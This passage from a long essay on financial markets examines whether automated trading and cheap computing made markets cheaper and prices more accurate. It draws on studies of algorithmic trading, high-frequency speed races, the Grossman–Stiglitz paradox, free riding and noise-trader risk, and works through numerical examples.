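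Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2007), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used a change in how the NYSE published quotes as a cleaner test. Until 2003, specialists' clerks typed the best bid and ask into the exchange's system by hand and could barely keep up. The exchange then let software publish a new quote whenever the order book changed, which greatly helped programs that trade on the latest quote. It began with six large stocks on 29 January 2003, added more than 200 over the next two months and switched the rest on 27 May. Because stocks switched at different times, the researchers could compare those that had switched with those still waiting, which removes the effect of market-wide events.

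The researchers could not see which orders came from programs, so they counted electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports) relative to the value of trading. Messages rose by about 50% in the most active stocks as the new system came in. They then estimated how the liquidity of 1,082 stocks changed with the part of the message traffic that the new system explained, between December 2002 and July 2003.

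In the largest fifth of stocks, more algorithmic trading narrowed the spread, according to results that Hendershott and colleagues presented in 2008. They measured algorithmic trading by the value traded per message, which falls as algorithmic trading rises. Each $100 fall cut the quoted half-spread by 0.52 basis points (hundredths of a percent) and the effective half-spread by 0.18. A fall of one standard deviation over the period, about $450, cut the effective half-spread by about 0.8 basis points, compared with an average of 3.6.

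The quoted spread narrowed by about 10%, but depth also shrank by about $3,500 for each unit, or roughly 4%. A buyer who pays 10% less on 96% of an order still pays less overall unless the last 4% costs more than 3.4 times the old spread, which is very unlikely in a large stock. The gain was therefore real, unlike the one in the invented example. The study found no reliable effect on spreads in smaller stocks, perhaps because most of them switched on the same day, which left little to compare.

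This is strong evidence that automation itself made trading cheaper, though it covers only large stocks over eight months. Spreads on the largest stocks were already levelling off by the end of 2005, because more and more of them had reached the one-cent minimum. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a 2026 survey, still relies on the published version of the same study for its statement that algorithms narrowed spreads.

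### Who took the dealers' place

Black expected dealers to lose money and exchanges to do without specialists. He was nearly right about the kinds of dealers that existed in his day. GAO reported that the revenue of NYSE specialist firms fell from $2.1 billion in 2000 to $902 million in 2004, and that of Nasdaq market makers from $9 billion to $2.5 billion. The NYSE had 25 specialist firms in 1999 and seven in 2004. Falling share prices and competition from new trading venues contributed to these declines, as they did to the fall in trading costs.

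By the late 2000s, high-frequency firms were doing the market making on most venues, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*.

Black's forecast makes sense if dealers must lose to better-informed traders whatever technology they use, but that premise turned out to be wrong. A person who quotes prices by hand can't react to every piece of news, so some quotes go stale and other traders trade against them. A program can monitor the news at almost no cost and cancel its quotes before they go stale. In the largest NYSE stocks, Hendershott and colleagues found that each extra unit of algorithmic trading reduced price impact by 0.53 basis points. Investors received 0.18 of that as a narrower effective half-spread. The other 0.35, about two thirds of the gain, went to liquidity suppliers.

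The researchers had expected competition to push that revenue down. They suggested that few firms had good algorithms at first, because new ones take time and money to build. Specialists took part in less of the trading after the switch, at least in the largest stocks, so the extra revenue probably went to other liquidity suppliers.

Hendershott and colleagues also noted that such programs may be a way to implement Black's index-linked orders. A program that receives index prices can adjust its orders much as Black's exchange would have done, but its message has to reach the exchange before somebody trades at the old price.

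### The race for speed

*The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) argues that this race is a flaw in the way exchanges work. The economist Eric Budish developed the argument with Peter Cramton and John Shim, using two products that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies: a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and SPY, a fund whose shares trade on exchanges around New York. Their prices move almost as one over a day, an hour or even a minute, but in 2011 the median correlation between their returns was only 0.10 over ten milliseconds (thousandths of a second) and 0.008 over one millisecond. Each product has its own order book, so when the futures price jumps, the fund's price takes a moment to follow.

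When the future jumps upwards, a firm offering SPY shares at the old price sends a message to cancel its offer, which is now too cheap. At the same moment, every other fast firm sends an order to buy at that price, which Budish and colleagues call *sniping*. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so only the first to arrive counts. If ten equally fast firms take part, one trying to cancel and nine trying to buy, the one with the offer loses nine times out of ten, even though all ten saw the same jump and none had private information.

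Firms that quote prices must recover these losses from ordinary investors. In the model, a fast firm can either quote or snipe, and the spread s settles where both pay equally well:

(rate at which investors arrive) × s/2 = (rate of jumps) × (average gain from a stale quote).

A trader who snipes a stale quote gains the size of the price jump minus half the spread, s, or nothing if the jump is smaller than half the spread. If every jump is 0.10 and investors arrive nine times as often as jumps, then 9 × s/2 = 0.10 − s/2, so half the spread is 0.01 and the whole spread is 0.02. Because the model leaves out informed traders, the cost of clerks and the risk of holding shares, competition would drive its spread to zero if there were no sniping.

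Faster computers did not remove the profit from arbitrage between the S&P 500 future and SPY. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded throughout. There were about a thousand opportunities a day, worth roughly $75 million a year. The profit comes from the size of the price jump, so faster computers change only who collects it and how soon.

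In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million, that cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. A firm that stayed on the old line would have lost almost every race, so firms had to keep paying for faster links to keep their place. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013) estimates that the faster connections were worth about $0.5 billion to traders in SPY between April 2010 and August 2012, and that investment in them was of about the same order. The model predicts this, since new firms enter until spending on speed uses up the whole prize, and investors pay for that spending through the spread.

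Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, identified races between traders for the same opportunity using the London Stock Exchange's record of every message, including the orders and cancellations that arrived too late. Price data would have shown that an opportunity existed, but not who competed for it. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the record covers 2.2 billion messages about the shares in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. For the hundred largest companies, Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute in each company's shares. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and together they made up about 20% of trading volume.

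An average race was worth only about half the smallest price step, and all races together came to about 0.5 basis points of the value traded, or 50 cents on a $10,000 purchase. Aquilina and colleagues put the amount at stake in stock markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year and estimated that a market design without such races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. These losses are substantial but much smaller than the fall in effective spreads after 2000. The $5 billion excludes electronic market makers' ordinary income from the spread, and they have to pay for cables and engineers out of it, so it is not a measure of their earnings.

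Budish proposes collecting orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and trading them all at one price. A firm would then usually gain nothing by arriving first within the interval, so firms would have to compete on price. If his diagnosis is right, exchange rules cause part of the remaining cost of trading, and more automation under the same rules will not remove that part.

### Why market makers leave when prices swing

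Averages over months mostly describe quiet days, but the spread equation also works for bad days. Suppose alarming news makes each jump 0.40 instead of 0.10, and jumps come as often as investors do. Then s/2 = 0.40 − s/2, so half the spread is 0.20. The whole spread widens twentyfold, from 0.02 to 0.40, although the computers are as fast and cheap as they were the day before.

In the model, somebody always quotes at the wider spread, but a real firm also has to worry about the shares it holds. If the invented stock has a daily volatility of 1%, a typical move over one of the 390 minutes in a US trading day is 1%/√390, or about 0.05 on a price of 100. With a half-spread of 0.01, a market maker who buys 10,000 shares and needs a minute to resell them is risking about 500 to earn 100. When daily volatility rises to 5%, the risk on the same position is about 2,500. If the firm won't risk more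 than 500, it must cut its bid to 2,000 shares. It may well stop quoting altogether, especially if its programs have never handled such prices or its staff suspect that the data are wrong.

Other firms make the same calculation at the same time. If five of them each cut their bids from 10,000 shares to 2,000, total bids fall from 50,000 shares to 10,000. A sale of 20,000 shares, which the earlier bids would have absorbed, now uses up every bid. The price drops further, every program measures higher volatility, and the firms cut their bids again.

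Most of these firms have no obligation to stay in the market, now that the specialists' duty to keep it orderly is gone. That duty did not guarantee an orderly market, as the crash of October 1987 showed, but it gave the exchange some power over a firm when quoting was unprofitable. A firm without the duty can cancel its quotes in milliseconds.

Signs of the mechanism appear even in the fairly ordinary months that Hendershott and colleagues studied. When a stock's daily volatility was one percentage point higher, half the effective spread was 0.69 basis points wider, so investors paid more. But price impact was 1.75 basis points higher, so the wider spread did not cover market makers' extra losses, and they earned 1.06 basis points less on each trade. These are associations, not results from a clean experiment like the switch to automatic quotes, and they come from a market that still had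 specialists on the floor. They do fit the idea that quoting becomes less attractive just when sellers need it most. Spreads had also spiked during the sharp market falls of 2001 and 2002. The flash crash of May 2010 is the best-known later case of buyers disappearing from an automated market.

Central bankers raised a similar concern about bonds in two committee reports published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in January 2016. BIS's *Fixed income market liquidity* (2016) found that dealers in many countries were cutting back on market making while demand for it grew. This had not raised the price of trading immediately, but it had led to "possibly increasingly fragile liquidity conditions". The companion report, BIS's *Electronic trading in fixed income markets* (2016), found improvements on some measures but warned that liquidity "may have become more fragile during stress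 episodes", a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Electronic Bond Trading May Sap Liquidity, BIS Says* (2016).

Automation was only one of the suspected causes. The BIS press release *International central bank committees release reports on fixed income markets* says algorithmic trading may make "seemingly ample liquidity" disappear faster at the first signs of trouble. It also cites banks' lower appetite for risk, tougher regulation, and central-bank policies that push investors into the same trades. Banking Day's *Palliative care ordered by BIS for stressed global fixed income markets* quotes the BIS as saying that dealers whose profits are squeezed by rising costs and falling market share may also have less reason to supply liquidity under stress.

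The BIS committees hedged these findings heavily, and bonds trade differently from shares, so the reports are weak evidence that computers made crises worse. They are better evidence that low trading costs today don't reliably predict whether people will find anyone to trade with in a crisis. In 2026, Britain's regulator raised a related concern about shares.

The first half of premise 1 therefore held, since trading became much cheaper and the staggered switch of 2003 shows that automation caused part of the fall in costs. The second half failed even if automated markets are no worse in a panic than the telephone markets they replaced, because the forecast needed reliable liquidity and traders can cancel cheap quotes at will. Merton and Bodie's innovation spiral can also run backwards. When volatility rises, market makers withdraw, trading costs go up, and some of the volume that had kept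 costs low goes elsewhere or waits.

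## Why cheaper information does not make prices perfect

A narrow spread makes it cheap to trade on knowledge about a company, but somebody still has to acquire that knowledge. According to Premise 2, prices are wrong because acquiring knowledge is costly, so machines that remove the cost will also remove the errors. Grossman and Stiglitz, whose theory Varian cited, published the standard objection in 1980, long before the optimists made their forecasts. The objection rules out a literally perfect market, but it weakens the optimists' case less than its reputation suggests.

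### Why anyone pays for research

If the price of the invented stock always reflected everything that research could uncover, an analyst who spent 20 on studying the company would learn only what anyone could infer from the price for free. She would stop paying for research, and so would everyone else. But once nobody did research, the price would reflect none, and the first person to pay for a study might discover that a share selling at 100 was worth 110. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), concluded that such a market has to settle at "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where prices are wrong by just enough to compensate the people who do the research that corrects them.

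Their model has one risky asset, a share whose eventual worth is θ + ε. Anyone can learn θ in advance by paying a cost c, while ε covers surprises that nobody can learn in advance, such as a flood next year. Traders who have paid buy more when θ is high, so the price rises with θ. Traders who have not paid try to infer θ from the price, but they can't do it exactly, because the number of shares on offer also varies at random and they don't see that number. A high price may mean that θ is high, or only that few shares were on offer.

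Traders switch between paying and not paying until both choices leave them equally well off. If all of them have the same aversion to risk, a, and the random quantities follow bell curves, this happens when

(variance of the share's worth to someone who knows only the price) / (variance to someone who has done the research) = e^(2ac).

The more research costs, the bigger the advantage it has to give. Now let ρ² stand for the informativeness of the price, which is its squared correlation with θ. It is 0 when the price reflects no research and 1 when it reflects all of it. Let n stand for the quality of the research, the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. The condition then becomes

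1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

The left side is the part of the research that the price still doesn't reflect. The equation holds as long as some traders pay for the research and others don't.

For the invented stock, let θ vary around 100 and ε around 0, each with a standard deviation of 10, so that n = 1. Let a be 0.01, so that an informed trader buys one more share for every 1 by which θ exceeds the price. Let the number of shares on offer per trader have a standard deviation of 1.

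| Cost of research | Traders who pay for it | Informativeness, ρ² | Typical error of someone who knows only the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 or more | none | 0 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.51 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 48% | 0.96 | 10.2 |
| 0.49 or less | all | 0.99 | 10.0 |

When the cost falls from 20 to 2, the price goes from reflecting half of what research can find to reflecting 96%. Better research (a higher n) and less risk-averse traders (a lower a) also make prices more informative. Machines plausibly lower the cost and improve the quality of research, at least, so the theorem alone does not refute the perfection forecast. The theorem rules out a price that reflects *all* costly research, but Merton and Bodie had claimed only that frictionless theory would be approximately valid. Grossman and Stiglitz wrote that they wanted to redefine market efficiency, not destroy it.

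The typical error in the last column never falls below 10, because half of the variance comes from events that nobody can study in advance. Under Premise 2, every error in a price results from costly information, but this error would remain even if research were free. Better machines might be able to forecast some of these events. If research could explain three quarters of the variance instead of half, the minimum would fall to about 7.

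Other results in the paper also weaken the optimists' case. More randomness in supply leaves ρ² unchanged in the model. The extra randomness hides more of what informed traders have learned, which makes research more valuable, and just enough additional traders pay for it to restore ρ² to its old level. With no randomness at all, the original paradox returns and the model has no equilibrium. So driving out noise traders, as in premise 3, would also remove the reward for doing research.

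There is little trade at both ends of the table, because people who all know the same things have little reason to trade with each other. Grossman and Stiglitz therefore expected very informative markets to be very thin, the opposite of what Merton and Bodie's innovation spiral implies. Real markets have not thinned. Daily trades in NYSE-listed stocks rose more than sevenfold between 2005 and 2009. Either traders' beliefs still differ widely or most trading has other motives, and we can't use the model to tell which because it leaves other motives out.

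The model also conflicts with Merton's hope for complete markets. Suppose somebody lists a contract that pays 1 if the share turns out to be worth more than 100. Its price also depends on θ. By comparing the two prices, a trader who has done no research can work out whether the share is expensive because the research was favourable or because few people were selling. Nobody then needs to pay for research. "There cannot be as many securities as states of nature", Grossman and Stiglitz wrote, at least while information costs anything. On their account, traders have less reason to gather information as a market approaches completeness.

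### Free riders in Santa Fe and in index funds

The model describes a balance between researchers and free riders but does not show how a market reaches it. Todd Kaplan's program in the 1990 tournament was a free rider in nearly the same sense, because it let the other programs haggle and then took the deal. Its share of the traders grew far beyond any such balance.

Fifteen of the thirty entries came from economists and nine from computer scientists. Kaplan told Varian that the other contestants wanted to prove their theories right, whereas he was a poor graduate student who wanted the $10,000. The organisers, Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992), reported that as long as the programs were varied, prices typically converged to the competitive equilibrium and the programs realised nearly 100% of the possible gains from trade. Kaplan's rule took a disproportionate share of those gains from the active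 bidders. *Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) reports that it beat programs that used statistical forecasts and explicit optimisation. Later entries designed specifically to beat it failed. When the organisers let successful programs multiply, Kaplan's rule displaced the active bidders it depended on.

Posada and López-Paredes (2008), in *How to Choose the Bidding Strategy in Continuous Double Auctions*, measured how much free riding a market can sustain. They simulated ten buyers and ten sellers with up to ten units each. Each buyer valued the first unit at 260 and the tenth at 170, while each seller's costs ran from 160 to 250, so the competitive price was 210. Some traders used Kaplan's rule, and the rest used one of two programs that actively bid and adjust to recent trades.

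Traders who waited earned more than active bidders in every mixture. While fewer than half of the traders waited, prices still converged to the competitive level. When half or more waited, the market collapsed unless the waiting traders were evenly divided between buyers and sellers. As the last active bidders disappeared, the gains from trade fell towards zero. This market needed a much larger share of active bidders than the one in Varian's account, where 5 or 10% of the total was enough. However, the Santa Fe organisers kept replenishing those bidders, and the two experiments used different rules.

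The outcome also depended on how traders chose their strategies. When they copied whoever had earned the most, nearly everyone ended up waiting, and after fifteen trading periods prices still scattered by 5.7% around the competitive level. When traders judged strategies by their own past experience, no strategy dominated and the scatter fell to 2.2%. Free riding doesn't have to destroy a market, but it did when traders copied the last period's winner without considering what would happen once everyone else did the same.

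Varian, who compared index funds to Kaplan's program, noted that index funds tend to outperform active managers in virtually every market, and asked who would set prices if everybody bought one. The tournament illustrates this question but is a poor guide to the answer. Each program had exact figures for what each unit was worth to it, so Kaplan's program avoided the work of negotiating rather than the cost of research.

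The Grossman and Stiglitz model is the better guide to index funds. In that model, research becomes more profitable as index funds grow, which limits their growth. In the table, when research costs 2, 48% of traders pay for it. If a fashion for index funds cut that share to 10%, the price would reveal so little that research would be worth 20 to a trader, ten times its cost, and some investors would notice and start paying for it. Index funds could leave prices very uninformative only if investors kept ignoring this growing profit, or if something other than the cost of research stopped them from collecting it.

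### The financial singularity

By 2015 computing had become cheap enough for people to ask whether the paradox still mattered. In the World Economic Forum's *What is the financial singularity, and will it ever happen?*, Robert Shiller, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, described an imagined future in which so many smart people and even smarter computers study the markets that every price is right, and investors may as well leave all decisions to a program. Some people thought this "financial singularity" was already close. One study had concluded that even Warren Buffett's record showed little outperformance after allowing for a few lesser-known risk factors, and a program could presumably buy exposure to those factors as easily as Buffett could.

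Shiller raised the Grossman and Stiglitz paradox, then conceded that much of it might not apply to computers. A person needs a decent income to bother with research, but a computer needs electricity, so a vanishingly small profit might be enough to keep it running. The table supports this: at a cost of 0.49, every trader pays for research and the price reflects 99% of it. His main objection was that existing markets looked nothing like this. He wrote that investors traded on hunches and on stories about new eras or looming depressions, and he cited the fall in Chinese share prices that summer. That objection is about the people in the market and leaves open what happens when computers make most of the decisions.

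### Studying companies or studying other traders

The concession depends on investors using cheap computing to study companies. *Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2017) models investors who choose between studying companies and studying other investors' orders. The noise in prices comes from people who trade for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects, such as hedging a risk elsewhere.

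Knowing about that noise is useful even to someone who knows nothing about the company. Suppose the invented stock drops from 100 to 97 and a program detects that a pension fund is selling to pay its pensioners. The program buys at 97 and waits for the price to recover. Or suppose the stock rises by 4 and the program can attribute 1 of that to a fund that had to buy. It can infer that the other 3 came from people who had done research, and so get their conclusion without doing the research itself. Programs can get this information from order flow, price trends or social media posts.

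Each investor has a limited capacity for analysis, K, which grows as technology improves. Farboodi and Veldkamp's *Long Run Growth of Financial Technology* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, writes the limit as

(precision about the company)² + χ × (precision about other traders' orders)² ≤ K,

where χ is the relative difficulty of analysing orders. Because of the squares, each further gain in precision uses more capacity than the one before. With K = 100 and χ = 1, an investor who only studies the company reaches a precision of 10. Giving up 2 of that buys a precision of 6 about orders, since 8² + 6² = 100.

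When technology is poor, investors study companies, because few trades contain any information and there is little to gain from sorting informed orders from uninformed ones. As technology improves, analyzing orders becomes profitable, and its value can rise as more investors do it. The price becomes more informative, so removing the remaining noise reveals more. Research into companies loses value when others do the same research, because they have already bought the underpriced shares. For a while, investors shift from studying companies to analyzing orders. In the long run both activities grow in fixed proportion, because orders contain information only if some investors study companies.

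In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, the price keeps getting more informative even as research into companies shrinks, because what the remaining researchers know spreads more widely. Liquidity, however, stops improving. Someone who buys the stock today will sell it later at a price that depends on what traders learn in the meantime. If those traders will have far more data, the price will react to far more things, which makes the stock riskier to hold. Buyers therefore demand a bigger discount to take extra shares, and a given sale moves the price as much as it did before, despite the additional computing.

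So the model is only a partial answer to Shiller's concession. It supports the optimists on price accuracy, and Farboodi and Veldkamp judged that more efficient data processing was probably a net benefit to the real economy. But the model also shows why nearly free computing need not eliminate nearly all pricing errors. Traders can use cheap computing to study each other as well as companies, and studying each other adds nothing to what is known about companies.

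### Patterns that are not there

Joseph Simonian makes a different objection in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026), a paper for the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts. He accepts that language models have pushed the cost of reading company filings and news close to zero, but argues that the expensive part is now finding out whether a pattern in that text is real. If an investor tests 10,000 possible signals, such as a change in how a chief executive talks, against twenty years of returns, about 500 would look predictive at the usual 5% significance level even if none were.

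The proportion of passing signals that are real matters more than the number that pass. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 signals really work and the test catches 80 of them. It also passes 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495, so only about one in seven of the signals that pass is real. If cheaper computing raises the number of candidates to a million, but still only 100 work, about 50,000 false signals pass and fewer than one in 600 of the passing signals is real.

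A stricter test helps, but it needs far more data. If a strategy's true average return is 5% a year with a volatility of 10%, it takes about 16 years of returns for the measured average to be two standard errors above zero, which is roughly the 5% significance level. Allowing for 10,000 attempts raises the threshold to about four and a half standard errors, which takes more than 80 years to reach. Computing power can't supply more years of market history. Signals that trade many times a day can be tested much sooner, which may be one reason automation has worked best at short horizons.

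According to Simonian, language models make testing even harder because their developers keep changing them. By the time an investor has collected enough returns to judge a signal from one version, the version in use may produce a different signal from the same text. He suggests freezing versions, which limits an investor to strategies that can be tested before the frozen model is out of date.

In effect, Simonian replaces the cost of information in the Grossman and Stiglitz equation with the cost of checking. Investors who check carefully earn their return from those who trade on false patterns. If so, prices stay imperfect however cheap reading becomes, and the main question is whether machines can also make checking cheap. Simonian calls the resulting efficiency "brittle". Prices may absorb news very quickly and still go wrong together when many models share a mistake, and this danger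 grows as investors adopt similar models.

Real signals also become less profitable over time. Simonian describes a steady decay as traders learn the pattern and a further loss as more money is invested using the same method. If the decay rate is 30% a year and half of the potential money is in the trade after three years, the signal then earns e^(−0.9) × 0.5, or about 20%, of its original profit. In his simulations, a modest increase in the rate of decay or crowding cuts the useful life of a text-based strategy from several years to less than two. He offers a theory and a simulation but no data on how language models have changed actual prices. He also acknowledges that the cost of fast networks and servers still keeps most imitators out of high-frequency trading.

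### Which patterns faded

Traders seem to have used up some of the patterns in past prices. Byrd and Balch (2019), in *Intra-day Equity Price Prediction using Deep Learning as a Measure of Market Efficiency*, trained the same simple programs on each year's data from 2003 to 2017 and tracked their profits. Because the programs stayed the same, a fall in profit suggests the market had become harder to predict.

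One program was a small neural network and the other a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no predictions. Both used minute-by-minute prices of the 500 most heavily traded US stocks. Shortly before the close each day, they picked the stocks likely to do better or worse than average in the time left, then bet equal sums on the first group and against the second. Byrd and Balch retrained them every month on the preceding year and tested them only on months not used in their training. A third program picked stocks at random. The dividing line was the end of September 2008, shortly before trading volume peaked.

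| | Daily return before (basis points) | Daily return after (basis points) | Correct picks before | Correct picks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 4.6 | −0.4 | 57.7% | 51.9% |
| Logistic regression | 4.9 | −0.9 | 57.6% | 51.9% |
| Random picks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.9% | 50.1% |

Over the early period the two learning programs roughly doubled their money. Their returns were already shrinking when the test began in 2003. Before the dividing line, returns fell as the high-frequency share of trading rose, with a correlation of −0.55, but afterwards there was no correlation. Byrd and Balch caution that high-frequency trading arrived in the United States only once, so the data amount to a single event, and that the financial crisis happened at the same time.

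Trading costs probably explain part of the result too, and Byrd and Balch do not mention deducting any. The strategy opened and closed every position within the day. In the largest stocks, Hendershott and colleagues had measured an average effective half-spread of 3.6 basis points in 2002 and 2003, so a round trip cost about 7. An ordinary investor would have lost money trading on a pattern worth less than 5 basis points. The pattern may have survived because it was too small to be worth trading, and disappeared when spreads narrowed. If so, cheap trading and cheap computing did what the optimists said they would, for predictions over minutes. Such a test does not measure whether the stock was worth 100 or 140 to begin with.

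Patterns over months have faded less completely. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), followed 97 characteristics that academic studies had found to predict which shares would do well. Returns to trading on them were 26% lower in the years after the original data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. False discoveries explain at most the 26% drop, which came before investors could have read the studies. The further drop of 32 percentage points seems to come from investors trading on what they had read. The remaining 42% of the original return survived even though the method was in print and any computer could follow it, so free information was evidently not enough to eliminate the patterns.

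### How well prices predict earnings

Predictable returns are an indirect sign of wrong prices. A more direct test is whether companies with high share prices go on to earn more. *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?* (Bai, Philippon and Savov, 2016) measured how much of the variation in companies' future earnings their current prices predict. The measure is 3 if companies whose prices are one standard deviation above the average later earn 3 more than average per 100 of assets. If they earn only 1 more, prices are a third as informative.

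By this measure, prices since 1960 have become better predictors of earnings three to five years ahead. The improvement is concentrated among companies with more institutional investors, more active trading, traded options and high expected growth. Prices have also become better predictors of how much companies invest, and investment has become a better predictor of their later cash flows.

This is evidence for the optimists, though it is weaker than the published conclusion suggests. In the first version of the paper, in December 2013, Bai and colleagues reported that the information in prices had *not* improved since 1960. They later revised the analysis and reversed the finding, which suggests that the result depends on how one measures it. The period also begins decades before automated trading, so the trend reveals little about the effect of computers specifically. And the measure compares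 companies with one another, so prices could rank them perfectly even if every share were 40% too expensive.

The improvement was also uneven. Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2022) found in *Where Has All the Data Gone?* that it came from large growth companies, whose high prices rest on expected future earnings. For small companies, and for "value" companies with low prices relative to their assets, the information in prices was flat or declining over the same period. They then used a model to separate changes in the amount of data investors have from changes in the companies themselves, and found that data about large, fast-growing companies had become more abundant relative to data about other companies.

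Their explanation is that data about a big company is worth more. Suppose a trader can take a position of 0.01% of a company without moving its price much, and an hour of analysis reveals a pricing error of 1%. The hour earns 200,000 if the company is worth 200 billion, but only 200 if it is worth 200 million. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of both analyses, but an investor with a limited number of analysts and machines still puts them on the large company first. The gap in the value of analysis widened as the biggest companies grew, which is the opposite of what Premise 2 predicts.

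Brian Weller tested the effect of algorithmic trading directly in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (2018) by measuring how much of a company's news reaches its share price before the company announces its earnings. Suppose the invented stock rises from 100 to 104 over the month that ends with the announcement. If it had already reached 103 before the announcement, people had found out most of the news for themselves. A price of only 101 would mean that few had tried to. Across 54,879 combinations of stock and quarter, Weller estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading reduced the information in prices before announcements by 9 to 13%.

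That finding is compatible with programs making prices react faster to news once it is out. It also fits the shift in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model but contradicts their conclusion that prices still grow more informative. A fund that spends months researching a company and needs two weeks to build a position earns less if programs detect its buying on the first day and push up the price. A large company has enough people studying it that losing a few may not matter, but a small one may be left with nobody researching it.

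## Noise traders and the volatility that remained

According to premise 3, noise traders lose their money to better-informed traders and drop out of the market. If Grossman and Stiglitz were right, the noise traders' exit would also end the reward for doing research. But noise traders have not disappeared. The computers that helped professionals also gave everyone else a cheap way to trade. The US stock market was more volatile between 1997 and 2021 than in the 35 years before.

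### Four buyers at 110

Suppose the invented stock, worth 100, trades at 110, and four people buy it. The first has read a takeover rumour and believes it. The second manages a pension fund and has to invest this month's contributions. The third is an analyst who valued the stock at 120 after careful research and bought it a week before a flood closed the factory. The fourth is a gambler who enjoys the thrill.

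Black (1986), in *Noise*, defined noise trading as "trading on noise as if it were information". That definition fits the believer in the rumour but not the pension fund, whose manager claims no special knowledge. Black discussed people who trade to raise or invest cash separately. Dow and Gorton (2006), in *Noise Traders*, use a broader definition. They count anyone who trades for reasons other than information, and they treat "noise trader" and "liquidity trader" as two names for the people who lose, on average, to the informed. The analyst isn't a noise trader under either definition because she had real information, which gives a trader an edge but doesn't guarantee a profit. The gambler is harder to classify. Black thought people trade on noise either because they mistake it for information or because they like trading, so his definition includes at least some gambling.

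An investor who reads an accurate, favourable report on a company a day after everyone else is in effect trading on noise, because the price already reflects it. Black thought that even informed traders could never be sure they weren't doing this.

Premise 3 fits only the trader who believes the rumour, because he may learn from his losses or run out of money. The pension fund accepts a small loss as the cost of getting its money invested, and the gambler accepts one as the cost of entertainment. Both can keep trading for as long as they have an income.

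### Friedman's argument

Milton Friedman made the classic case for premise 3 in a 1953 essay on exchange rates. He argued that speculators who push prices away from value have to buy when prices are high and sell when they are low, so they should lose money and go broke. The survivors should be people who buy low and sell high, which steadies prices. Eugene Fama made a similar argument about shares in 1965.

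The mechanism can be very slow. A noise trader whose choices cost him 2% a year compared with holding an index fund takes 34 years to end up with half the money he would otherwise have had. He may not notice the loss. If his returns typically differ from the index by 10 percentage points a year in either direction, he needs about 100 years of records to distinguish the 2% shortfall from luck at two standard errors.

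Successful investors also leave the market. In his Nobel lecture, *Speculative Asset Prices*, Shiller (2014) pointed out that skilled investors usually start with little money, need many years to build up enough to influence a market, and then retire or lose interest. Trading programs don't retire, so automation weakens this objection. It does less to answer Dow and Gorton's objection that a fund manager who has found nothing worth buying may trade anyway to look busy. This is rational, and because his clients bear the losses, he can continue until they realize what he is doing.

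### How opinion creates risk

These objections concern how fast noise traders lose money. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990), De Long, Shleifer and colleagues asked whether noise traders have to lose money at all, and whether informed traders would correct their mistakes in the meantime.

Their model has two assets that pay the same certain dividend, r, every year forever. Anyone can create the safe asset or cash it in at a price of 1. The other asset is fixed in quantity at one unit per investor, so people have to buy it from each other. Its fundamental value is also 1, because it pays the same income. Investors live for two periods, buying when young and selling to the next generation when old. They all dislike risk and value a portfolio at its expected wealth minus γ times the variance of that wealth.

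A fraction μ of each generation are noise traders, who all misjudge next year's price by the same amount, ρ. This error varies randomly from one generation to the next along a bell curve with an average of ρ* and a standard deviation of σ. The informed traders know all of this, but they can't know what the next generation's error will be.

Each informed trader buys an amount equal to the expected gain per unit, divided by 2γ times the variance of next year's price. A noise trader does the same sum with ρ added to the expected gain. Total demand has to equal the fixed supply, which gives the price:

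p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)

In the price formula, the 1 is the fundamental value. The second term is the difference between noise traders' mood today and their average mood, and it makes the price fluctuate. The third term is their average mood, divided by r because future generations will repeat the mistake every year. The last term is the discount everyone demands for holding an asset they will have to sell to people whose opinions they can't foresee.

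Now take an interest rate of 5%, let half of the investors be noise traders, and set σ at 0.1 and γ at 1. Suppose the noise traders are right on average, so that ρ* is zero. The discount comes to

2 × 1 × 0.25 × 0.01 / (0.05 × 1.1025) ≈ 0.091,

so the asset trades at about 0.91 on average, 9% below its value. The price varies around that level with a standard deviation of 0.048. A buyer at the average price earns 5.5% a year instead of 5%, from an asset whose income is every bit as certain as the safe one's. The only risk comes from other people's opinions.

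Informed traders in this model bet heavily against the noise traders. Suppose one generation of noise traders is pessimistic, with ρ at −0.1, so that the price drops to about 0.86. Each informed trader then buys 12 units, while each noise trader sells 10 borrowed units. The informed trader expects to make 0.65 on the position, but the profit has a standard deviation of 0.57, and the chance of a loss is about one in eight. Buying more would add more risk than the extra expected profit justifies, so the price stays at 0.86 even though half the traders know the asset is worth 1.

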